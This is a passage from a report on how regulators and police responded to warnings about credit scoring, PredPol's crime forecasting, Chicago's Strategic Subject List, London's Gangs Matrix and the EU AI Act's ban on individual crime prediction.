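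The duty to give reasons, which the circulars described, remains. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organization, pointed out that withdrawing the circulars did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test also left the duty in place. Because the circulars were non-binding, they never counted as uptake, so their withdrawal is not a reversal. The practical loss is in enforcement, which the CFPB said it was reducing.

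Colorado will also require banks, from January 1, 2027, to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Europe's unused right

France passed its data protection law on January 6, 1978, after a newspaper revealed a government plan to link files on citizens. Article 2 prohibited public bodies and companies from relying solely on an automated profile to make a decision that judged someone's behavior. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

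The European Union adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 1998. It gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 25, 2018. It allows such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. People generally still have safeguards in these cases, such as the right to have a human review the decision. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

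Credit bureaus avoided these rules because one company calculated the score and another decided whether to lend. In Germany, the bureau SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. If a bank employee approved a refusal, the decision was no longer "solely" automated. The bank usually could not explain the score because it did not have the formula.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted much of this reasoning in January 2014. SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about a woman who wanted to finance a car, and she later sued to learn how it calculated her score. The court held that she could find out which data SCHUFA had used, but that the weights were a trade secret. It also held that a score was not an automated decision if it only informed a human's final decision.

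The case that overturned this view began with a loan applicant who complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018. SCHUFA had disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the weights. The authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and the applicant went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. On December 7, 2023, the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the bureau would owe them no explanation and the lender could not give one. It left the German judges to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

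On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled further on what an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the bureau must explain in intelligible terms how it used the customer's data to reach the result. Disclosing the formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. The applicant with 100 points, for example, could be told that a three-year-old account would have raised her score to 115, enough to pass. This is more useful than the list of reasons she would get in the United States. If a bureau claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

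The 1995 text already covered creditworthiness, so the Court could have ruled on scores much earlier if a suitable case had reached it. But it interprets EU law mainly when a national court asks it to, and few people will litigate for years over a small loan or a €10 phone contract, especially since a win might bring only an explanation. Individual complaints were therefore a weak way to enforce the right, and the 2014 German ruling probably discouraged other claimants.

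The EU's AI Act will impose duties on developers and lenders whether or not anyone has complained. It bans some uses of AI, such as certain predictions that a person will commit a crime, and classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). If the new date holds, the duties will begin more than six years after the European Commission proposed the law in 2021.

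### Why secrecy was easier to remedy

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's complaint to FTC support for disclosure | November 1997 – September 2000 | 2 years, 10 months |
| FTC support to California law | September 21–29, 2000 | 8 days |
| California law to effect | September 2000 – July 2001 | 9 months |
| Fisher's complaint to free scores after refusal | November 1997 – July 2011 | 13 years, 8 months |
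| EU directive to SCHUFA judgment | October 1995 – December 2023 | 28 years, 1 month |

The eight-day decision delay makes California look faster than it was, because its Senate had passed the bill four months before the FTC testified. Even so, Americans could buy their scores less than three and a half years after Fisher's complaint. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, took 25 years to report on unequal effects, and no federal limit on them followed. Measured from 1989, when the general-purpose score appeared, access to scores still took only about 12 years.

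Showing that the scores were secret required no statistical study, since nobody denied it. Disclosure also left the formula and lending decisions unchanged, whereas reducing unequal effects might have meant removing a variable that predicted default. Fair Isaac could even charge for disclosure, and E-Loan, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had pressed for more openness. Fortney, by then a lawyer for the finance industry, told Congress in 2010 that many concerns about scoring came from a perceived lack of transparency. She supported informing consumers but opposed proposals to keep medical debts and student loan defaults out of credit records.

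This explanation is harder to apply to Europe. SCHUFA readily disclosed applicants' scores but fought disclosure of the weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. American companies also released scores and kept the exact formula secret. Secrecy was therefore easy to remedy only where disclosure did little harm to the company, and getting the formula explained took about as long in Europe as getting unequal effects recognized did in the United States.

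Giving borrowers access to their scores did little to address the other complaint, about differences between groups. A borrower who sees her own score cannot tell from it whether her group's average is lower, or why.

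## Predicting where crime will happen in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz

Outsiders could test crime prediction software more easily than credit scoring, whose critics waited decades for data that linked scores to race. PredPol, the best-known American vendor, had published its algorithm, and a local group had collected Oakland's crime records, so outsiders could run the algorithm on those records. Los Angeles and Santa Cruz both began using PredPol's software in 2011. Two researchers published a test of the algorithm in 2016, and by the end of June 2020 Los Angeles had dropped the software and Santa Cruz had banned it. It is harder to show that the test, or any other warning, led to either decision.

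### From crime reports to boxes on a map

PredPol's method comes from seismology. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely nearby for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for burglaries on its block. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) tested. It divides the map into squares 150 meters (about 500 feet) on a side and calculates an expected crime rate for each:

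rate = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over past crimes in the square

The background rate, μ, is high if the square had many crimes over the past year. Each past crime adds a temporary increase that shrinks as t, the number of days since it happened, grows. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. To estimate these values, the software gives each past crime a probability of being an aftershock, fits the formula to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

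Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A square with a background rate of 0.010 crimes a day had one break-in yesterday and another a week ago. These raise its rate by 0.018 and 0.010, to 0.038. A second square has a background rate of 0.030 but no recent crimes, so it ranks lower. If another week passes without a crime in either square, the first square's rate falls to 0.024 and the second ranks higher.

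The software marked the 20 highest-ranked squares in each police division, usually for a 12-hour shift. Officers got the map at roll call and were supposed to spend their spare time in those squares. By early 2019 the LAPD used the software only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

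### Two districts with equal crime

Patrols add to the records that later forecasts rely on. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled the consequences with an urn of colored balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball and sends the only patrol to the matching district. They then put the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, add another of the same color.

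Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, so a visit to either has a 10% chance of finding a crime, but A starts with more records. On average, the next 1,000 days look like this.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Patrol visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Records at the end | 120 | 80 |

District A still has 60% of the records and gets 60% of the patrols. The new data seem to confirm the map, and nothing in the process corrects it. Any single run can drift in either direction, especially when there are few records. A's long-run share of patrols has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points if the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, but 15 points if it starts with 6 and 4.

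If two districts have equal crime, the loop preserves the original imbalance on average. It sends every patrol to one district only if their crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if visits find crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B, B eventually gets every patrol. If B starts with 40 records and A with 60, a rough calculation gives about 65,000 visits before B draws level. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. In a simulation based on Oakland, one neighborhood should have received 57% of the patrols and ended up with all of them within 1,000 days.

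Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. The department keeps each crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example, it would keep 40% of the 60 crimes found in A and 60% of the 40 found in B. That makes 24 new records for each district, so the totals begin to even out.

Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people can call the police regardless of where officers patrol. When the researchers gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. The loop should therefore be weaker for car theft, which police mostly learn about from owners, than for drug possession, which they mostly find themselves.

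### The warnings

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described a similar effect in *Against Prediction* (2007), four years before police began using PredPol. If police concentrate on a group because more of its members have records, they catch more of its members, and the group's share of arrests can grow beyond its share of crime. Harcourt was writing about profiling and parole decisions, so this report doesn't count the book as a warning about a specific system, but it does support Genus and Stirling's point about learning from similar decisions.

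The delay is counted from October 2016, when Kristian Lum and William Isaac published *To predict and serve?*. Activists, legal scholars and some police chiefs had already voiced concerns, but Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on real police records. To judge the result, they needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug crime and estimated it by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's.

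Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely nonwhite, low-income areas, West Oakland and the blocks around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac used the algorithm to make a forecast for every day of 2011. Police following these forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra crimes entered the records, the forecasts increasingly concentrated on the same places.

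However, PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company avoided it because police can enforce drug laws selectively. He thus accepted that selective enforcement distorts records, but not that this affected his product. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because the health survey provided an independent check. She added that the drug records included incidents without an arrest, much like the data PredPol used. Her reply is fair but incomplete. The study shows what the algorithm does with skewed records, but it could not measure how skewed Los Angeles's car theft records were, and the extra 20% was an assumption.

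The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition were the main local campaigners in Los Angeles. In May 2018 they published a report critical of the police department's predictive policing and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, argued that the department's tools relied on data collected through racial profiling, Courthouse News reported. In 2019 the legal and technology scholars Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford extended the argument beyond one city in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, warning that records from periods of unlawful or biased policing could be used to make forecasts.

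### The field trials

The best evidence for the software came from trials that Mohler and colleagues ran between 2011 and 2013 in three Los Angeles divisions and two districts of Kent, England. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately picked boxes. In Los Angeles, officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

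The algorithm predicted where crimes would happen more accurately than the analysts did. The researchers tested each map's accuracy when officers were not using it, so that patrols would not affect the comparison. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of the target crimes occurred in the algorithm's boxes and 2.1% in the analyst's. In Kent, the corresponding figures were 9.8% and 6.8% in one district and 6.8% and 4.0% in the other.

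The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. On days when officers used its map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that corresponds to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The association on the analysts' days was about half as strong and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two associations is smaller than its standard error. Patrol time was also not randomized. Officers visited boxes when they had no calls to answer, and they have less free time on days with more crime, which could produce the association even if the patrols deterred nobody. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62, though a trial that short could easily miss an effect of the claimed size.

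Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisors. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. A later study of the Los Angeles trial, also by PredPol's founders, found that minorities made up about the same proportion of arrests whether officers used the software's map or the analysts' map. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both relied on police records and could have had the same bias.

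### The inspector general's review

On August 14, 2018, the civilian commission that oversees the LAPD asked its inspector general to review PredPol and Operation LASER. Under LASER, which also began in 2011, analysts marked zones of gun and gang violence for extra patrols and drew up lists of "chronic offenders". The inspector general reported on March 12, 2019.

LASER's records were poor. Police areas chose offenders inconsistently, and parked, unoccupied cars accounted for 51% of the hours that vehicles spent in the zones, partly because some zones included police facilities. In 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% outside them. MyNewsLA reported that the racial makeup of the listed offenders was comparable to that of people arrested for violent crimes, but this comparison cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

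PredPol was also hard to evaluate. For 2018, one tracking system recorded 3,877 patrol hours in PredPol boxes in the Devonshire area, and another recorded 901. For the Harbor area, the same systems recorded 9 and 373 hours. Location data for January 2019 showed 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and about three-quarters of them lasted less than a minute, compared with an average of 20 minutes during the field trials. The inspector general could not tell whether the software reduced crime, thought that its effect on residents was probably limited, and did not find it biased. An officer who drives past a box in 30 seconds will record few new crimes there, so the feedback loop was probably weak in Los Angeles by then.

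### Why the two cities stopped

The LAPD had stopped issuing its offender lists in August 2018 but did not tell the public until the following March. On April 10, 2019, a day after commissioners questioned the programs at a public meeting, Chief Michel Moore and other leaders ended LASER altogether. A spokesman said the data were inconsistent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The link between warning and response is fairly clear, because the campaigners had asked for a review, the review found bad data, and the department gave that as its reason for ending the program.

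The department kept using PredPol for another year. In October 2019 it promised to consult residents, publish regular reports and create a unit to oversee its data programs. The same month, about 450 academics signed a letter, organized by the campaigners, that rejected the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm. On March 9, 2020, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) complained to the commission that it "continues to willfully neglect" their concerns.

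Five weeks later, in a memo dated April 15, Moore ended the use of PredPol immediately. He cited the city's financial crisis, the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts, BuzzFeed News reported. He also spoke of projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that community organizing was the real reason.

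Cost could explain the decision if the company was about to start charging, which would fit the memo's reference to new contracts. A year earlier, the inspector general had written that the LAPD was getting the software free. The campaigners' own letter weakens their account, because it shows that the commission had not given in by March. Cost and campaigning most likely both contributed. After years of criticism and a review that could not find a benefit, PredPol was easy to cut when money ran short. The protests of 2020 played no part in the Los Angeles decision, because they followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis on May 25, almost six weeks after the memo.

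Santa Cruz police stopped using the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became police chief and imposed a moratorium. He later said that the department had used the forecasts purely for enforcement and not to solve problems with residents, which led to conflict. The protests came later but may explain the timing of the ban, which the city council passed unanimously in June 2020. At the same meeting, the council agreed to evaluate other police reforms following Floyd's death.

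By then the city had little to lose from a ban, since its police had not used the software for three years. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union heard nobody speak against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*. Even PredPol supported the ordinance, which lets the technology return if the council passes new legislation and finds that the technology cannot perpetuate bias. MacDonald was confident that his product already met the condition on bias.

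| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac to Santa Cruz moratorium | 2016 – 2017 | 1 year |
| Lum and Isaac to end of PredPol in Los Angeles | October 2016 – April 2020 | 3 years, 6 months |
| Lum and Isaac to Santa Cruz ban | October 2016 – June 2020 | 3 years, 8 months |
| Coalition's report to end of LASER | May 2018 – April 2019 | 11 months |

The Santa Cruz ban came 13 years after Harcourt's book. The delay in Los Angeles cannot be divided into time spent recognizing the problem and time spent deciding what to do, because the LAPD dropped PredPol without acknowledging that its forecasts were biased. Both cities moved much faster than the federal government did on credit scores. A police chief can stop using a program by memo, and neither department depended on PredPol as lenders depend on credit scores.

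### The actual predictions

Nobody outside PredPol and its customers analyzed the company's real forecasts on a large scale until 2021, after both cities had stopped using them. Gizmodo had found millions of the predictions on an unsecured server, and it worked with The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, to analyze 5.9 million of them, made for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and January 2021.

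The software predicted crime more often in neighborhoods with larger Black and Latino populations. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. That was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 of the 38, low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas.

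These figures show where the software placed its boxes, but not whether the predictions were accurate. If more thefts happen in poor neighborhoods, an accurate forecast will also put more boxes there. The Markup could rarely find out how officers used the predictions, because most departments refused to release the data. In the 11 departments that provided arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction.

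The company already had some reason to expect unequal results. In 2018 one of its founders led a study which estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". He said PredPol had not given the study to its police customers because it was independent academic work.

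His argument has some force if police respond to a box with a visible patrol that scares off car thieves, but much less if they stop and search whoever is there. The forecasts don't determine whether residents get patrols or searches.

### The evidence and the product since 2020

Later research has added little support for the claim that such software reduces crime. A review presented at a workshop in June 2024 covered 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six combined randomization with a real-world experiment, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), and the PredPol trials are not among them. The six had mixed results. In Philadelphia, marked police cars in the predicted areas were associated with 31% less property crime, but no type of patrol changed violent crime. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect.

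The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, still calls predictive policing promising but unproven as a standalone purchase. It finds better evidence for open methods that map features such as bus stops and vacant buildings, which can suggest remedies other than more patrols. It also cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that they almost never matched a reported crime. Forecasts this local will usually miss, because a single block rarely has a theft in a given shift. Even in the Los Angeles trials, only about one in a hundred of the algorithm's boxes contained a target crime.

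PredPol stayed in business after losing Los Angeles as a client. Eighteen of the 38 agencies in The Markup's analysis were still receiving predictions in the last week of January 2021. Eleven others had stopped in 2020, five of them before George Floyd's death. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, later took over its clients and now includes prediction in a wider set of police products, according to R Street.

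In Los Angeles, campaigners say that the old approach came back under another name. An essay published by the LPE Project points out that the LAPD announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the same month that it dropped PredPol. The timing is suggestive, but the announcement alone does not show that the new program used the same kind of forecasts, and it would be a reversal only if it did. It may also become harder to tell when a police force is using prediction. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, told the 2024 workshop that forecasting tools may soon come built into the case management systems that officers use every day, whether or not their departments choose them.

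## Lists of people predicted to offend in Chicago and London, and the European ban

PredPol's boxes lasted for a shift and applied to anyone inside them. A person-based system attaches a score to a person's name and address, and other people can copy the score into an arrest report or pass it to a landlord. Chicago and London began scoring people in 2012, and both had stopped using those systems by February 2024. A year later, the European Union banned some predictions of this kind.

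### How Chicago scored people

The Chicago Police Department wanted to predict who was likely to be involved in a shooting, as either shooter or victim. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models from police records. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which estimated only a person's risk of being murdered. It had two inputs, both based on joint arrests. If police once arrested Adam with Ben, who was later murdered, Adam has a first-degree link to a murder victim. If police also arrested Adam with Carl, and on another occasion arrested Carl with Dan, who was later murdered, Adam has a second-degree link as well.

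The model counted each person's links over the past five years, gave more weight to recent ones, and fitted a curve on which each extra link raised the risk by more than the one before. It gave a few people with many links risks thousands of times that of the general public, which the evaluators suspected was due to the shape of the curve. The scores stopped at "500+".

On March 26, 2013, the department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List. Each police district was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and anyone with the maximum score, but headquarters staff changed some of the names using their own judgment.

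Later versions used more of a person's record, including their age at their latest arrest, arrests for weapons and drugs, and the times they had been shot or assaulted. They also covered far more people, with 399,412 scored by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a nonviolent misdemeanor. Although the program was meant partly to protect likely victims, it left out people who had been shot but never arrested, because the department assigned identification numbers only to people it arrested.

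Police and outreach workers visited some people with high scores to offer social services and warn them about the consequences of further crime. Under department rules, a person they had visited could face harsher charges at their next arrest. District commanders could also use the score when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers mentioned scores in arrest reports.

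### RAND's evaluation

Saunders and her colleagues worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that the department had hired to evaluate the program. The department refused to choose listed people at random, so the researchers had to look for other comparisons.

Researchers first examined monthly homicides in Chicago from 2004 to 2014. After the list appeared, there were 3.9 fewer homicides a month than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers then repeated the calculation six times, pretending that the list had started in each of the six preceding months, and every false starting date gave a larger drop than the real one. Homicides were already falling, and the list did not make them fall faster.

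RAND also compared the 426 listed people with others who had similar records. It drew the comparison group from 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a murder victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. Over the next year, listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be shot or murdered, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

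That last figure rests on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues tested four kinds of victimization and arrest separately, and this was the only one that showed a clear difference. The direction of the effect is believable because the police said they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, people became suspects because the model had picked them out as possible murder victims. The evaluators allowed that this might have helped solve crimes, but arrest figures alone cannot show how many of the suspects were guilty.

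Three of the 426 were murdered within the year. That is 0.7%, or 233 times the rate for an average Chicago resident, so the model had identified people in unusual danger. But the city had 405 homicides over the same period, so even perfect police protection for everyone on the list would have prevented only three of them.

In practice they offered little protection. Headquarters gave commanders almost no instructions, and more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations that RAND observed at management meetings did not mention the list. Most districts just told officers to make more contact with the people on it. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether such a list could prevent shootings if it came with a serious program of help.

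### Why the list survived a negative evaluation

RAND's findings came out on August 12, 2016. According to the technology policy group Upturn (2017), the police disputed them and announced that they were already using the fifth version of the model. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest scorers under a newer version had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. On the original list, 6.8% had been shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months. The newer forecasts were probably better, even allowing for the longer period, but they could prevent shootings only if someone used them effectively.

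Nobody evaluated versions two through five, so the department could answer a study of the first version by pointing to the fifth. This will be a common problem with software, because an evaluation takes years and a new version may take months. The answer was especially weak in this case because the scores were out of date. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had not updated them between August 2016, when RAND published the study, and January 2019, so a person's score stayed the same for almost two and a half years whatever they did.

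The department also had reasons to keep the program. Federal grants worth $3.8 million paid for it, and Chicago had 773 homicides in 2016. After that, the program became an often-cited part of the police response to violence, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. RAND could publish its conclusions but had no power to end the program.

The department told the inspector general in August 2019 that it would end the program. The grant ran out on September 30, and the department stopped using the scores on November 1. It had made no plan to pay for the models itself and had not obtained the algorithm from the university. The inspector general's staff had been asking questions since at least that April, which may have helped, but the end of the grant explains the date better. Los Angeles also dropped PredPol when money was short.

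The inspector general's advisory followed on January 23, 2020. It criticized the department for treating arrests like convictions, so people kept their higher scores even after a court acquitted them. All sworn officers could look up anyone's score, and nobody monitored why they did so. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement. Officers also misunderstood who was on the list. About 16% of the people on it were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed 95%.

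### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) created the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after riots the previous summer. It relied more on officers' judgment than the Chicago models did. Police in each borough decided who belonged to a gang, supposedly using intelligence from more than one source. According to the Met's website, they then scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offenses and on intelligence about weapons or gang conflict. Each person was rated red, amber or green based on their score, with red the highest risk. As in Chicago, the list mixed likely offenders with likely victims.

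The human rights organization Amnesty International had raised concerns by October 2017, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation. Amnesty published its report in May 2018. In November the ICO issued an enforcement notice, a binding order that gave the Met six months to comply.

The regulator's press release, republished by the privacy blogger Dissent (2018), lists serious breaches of data protection law. The Met did not clearly separate victims from perpetrators. It shared the whole list with other organizations without distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk ones. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the main list and continued to monitor them. These failings could distress the young Black men who made up a disproportionate share of the list.

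The order did not close the Matrix. The ICO said that the database had a valid purpose and that it did not want to prevent "this vital work". A month later, the Mayor of London's *Review of the MPS Gangs Violence Matrix* called the Matrix a necessary tool. The review found that young Black men were overrepresented even relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims, and recommended an overhaul. BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reported that the Met had removed the names and that the ICO said it was satisfied.

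The Met's case for keeping the list relied on the mayor's data on about 7,000 people. Their recorded offending rose before police added them, dropped sharply while they were on the list and declined more slowly after they came off. The Met inferred that the Matrix saved lives. However, police tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, so it would probably fall somewhat anyway. Many people on the list were also in prison, including 1,063 of the 2,552 listed when the BBC reported. Awate Suleiman, a musician who later sued the Met, said the mayor's office claimed to have allowed for people maturing with age, but a before-and-after pattern is still weak evidence that being on the list changed anyone's behavior.

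Suleiman feared he was on the Matrix and spent more than 30 months trying to find out. In February 2022 the civil liberties organization Liberty sued on behalf of him and UNJUST UK, a group that campaigns against discrimination in criminal justice. The Met told him he was not on it only after Liberty sued.

The two sides settled in November 2022, days before the hearing. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), the Met admitted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and breached the right to private and family life. It agreed to remove most people from the list and, with a few specified exceptions, to tell those who asked whether they were on it.

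The Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) gives a milder account, crediting the removal of more than 1,100 people, 65% of the list, to a review that the mayor's office had published on October 31. The review found that the racial imbalance persisted. But the mayor's office had reported the same imbalance in 2018, and the Met had kept the list. The approaching hearing better explains the change in November 2022.

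The Met promised a complete redesign, then gave up on the Matrix and stopped using it on February 13, 2024.

The ICO acted fairly quickly because it could apply a law already in force and demand the records it needed. It did not have to prove that the scores were inaccurate or that the Matrix failed to reduce violence. Because the ICO relied on that law, its order dealt with how the Met kept and shared the data, and the Met could comply without giving up the list. Ending the Matrix required a challenge to the list itself, and the people with the strongest grounds to bring one often did not know they were on it.

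### What the European Union banned

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its list of prohibited practices did not include crime prediction. That September, Fair Trials, a criminal justice organization, called for a ban. On March 1, 2022, Fair Trials and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, led more than 40 organizations in a joint appeal, *Civil society calls on the EU to ban predictive AI systems* (2022).

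The campaigners wanted to ban predictions about places as well as people, but they never persuaded the European Parliament to include places. Its two lead committees supported a ban only on predictions about individuals. Campaigners tried again while the Parliament was negotiating the final text with the member states' governments. In July 2023, Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023) called for a ban that included systems targeting "locations or areas".

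Fair Trials' *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems* reports that governments pushed hard in the negotiations to weaken the prohibitions, and calls the result significantly weaker than the version the Parliament had approved that June. The governments also won an exemption from the whole Act for national security.

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

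The ban applies if police use a program to predict who will commit burglary from only residents' ages, addresses and debts. It does not apply if detectives already have a witness who saw a suspect leave the burgled house and use software to help them assess that evidence. It also does not apply to a program that marks streets where burglaries are likely without profiling individuals.

The word "solely" gives police the most room to avoid the ban. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that the Commission's guidelines are meant to limit this room by requiring any additional element in the assessment to be real, substantial and meaningful. An officer merely approving the computer's answer should therefore not be enough.

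The ban probably would not have stopped either city's list. Chicago's first model predicted who would be murdered, not who would commit a crime. Later versions come closer to what the ban covers, since they scored people automatically from their records, but the department could have argued that officers also used other information. London's police used intelligence to select people before scoring them, and could have said that the score only supported a human decision.

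A system that predicts individual offending but is not banned usually counts as high-risk under the Act, as credit scoring does, so the safeguards for it are also postponed to December 2027. Dutch probation officers used one such system, OxRec, about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, until an investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it.

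Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2, 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's evaluation to end of Chicago's scores | August 12, 2016 – November 1, 2019 | 3 years, 2 months |
| Amnesty's concerns to ICO's order | October 2017 – November 2018 | 1 year, 1 month |
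| ICO's order to settlement | November 2018 – November 2022 | 4 years |
| Settlement to end of Gangs Matrix | November 2022 – February 2024 | 1 year, 3 months |
| Fair Trials' call to European ban in effect | September 2021 – February 2025 | 3 years, 5 months |

The Chicago delay is counted from RAND's evaluation because that was the first outside test of the list. Journalists' questions in 2014 about whether the list amounted to racial profiling are not counted as a warning. The London delay, from Amnesty's concerns to closure, was 6 years and 4 months. The European figure is only roughly comparable with the others because Fair Trials objected to a whole class of systems.

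### New lists and new targets

The Met replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which also scores named people to find the most violent. Ffrench and Whitfield, who worked on the case against the Matrix for UNJUST UK and Liberty, acknowledge that the new tool scores people more systematically, based on various offenses, keeps them on the list for only a limited time, and does not share their information with partner agencies. But 67% of the people on it in May 2024 were Black, compared with 80% on the Matrix in 2022. Under this report's definition, the replacement is a partial reversal, because the Met resumed scoring individuals but not the indiscriminate sharing that the ICO had ordered it to stop.

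In February 2025, Amnesty reported that police forces across the United Kingdom were using software to predict where crimes would happen or who would commit them, and it called for a ban. The European ban does not apply there because Britain has left the EU.

In November 2025, the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol was using license plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Local police then stopped some of them, often giving a minor traffic violation as the reason. Giving that reason makes the warning about such algorithms harder to act on, because a driver who thinks he was pulled over for speeding has no reason to ask about an algorithm. The program does not reverse Chicago's decision, since the system belongs to a different agency.

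## Hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar

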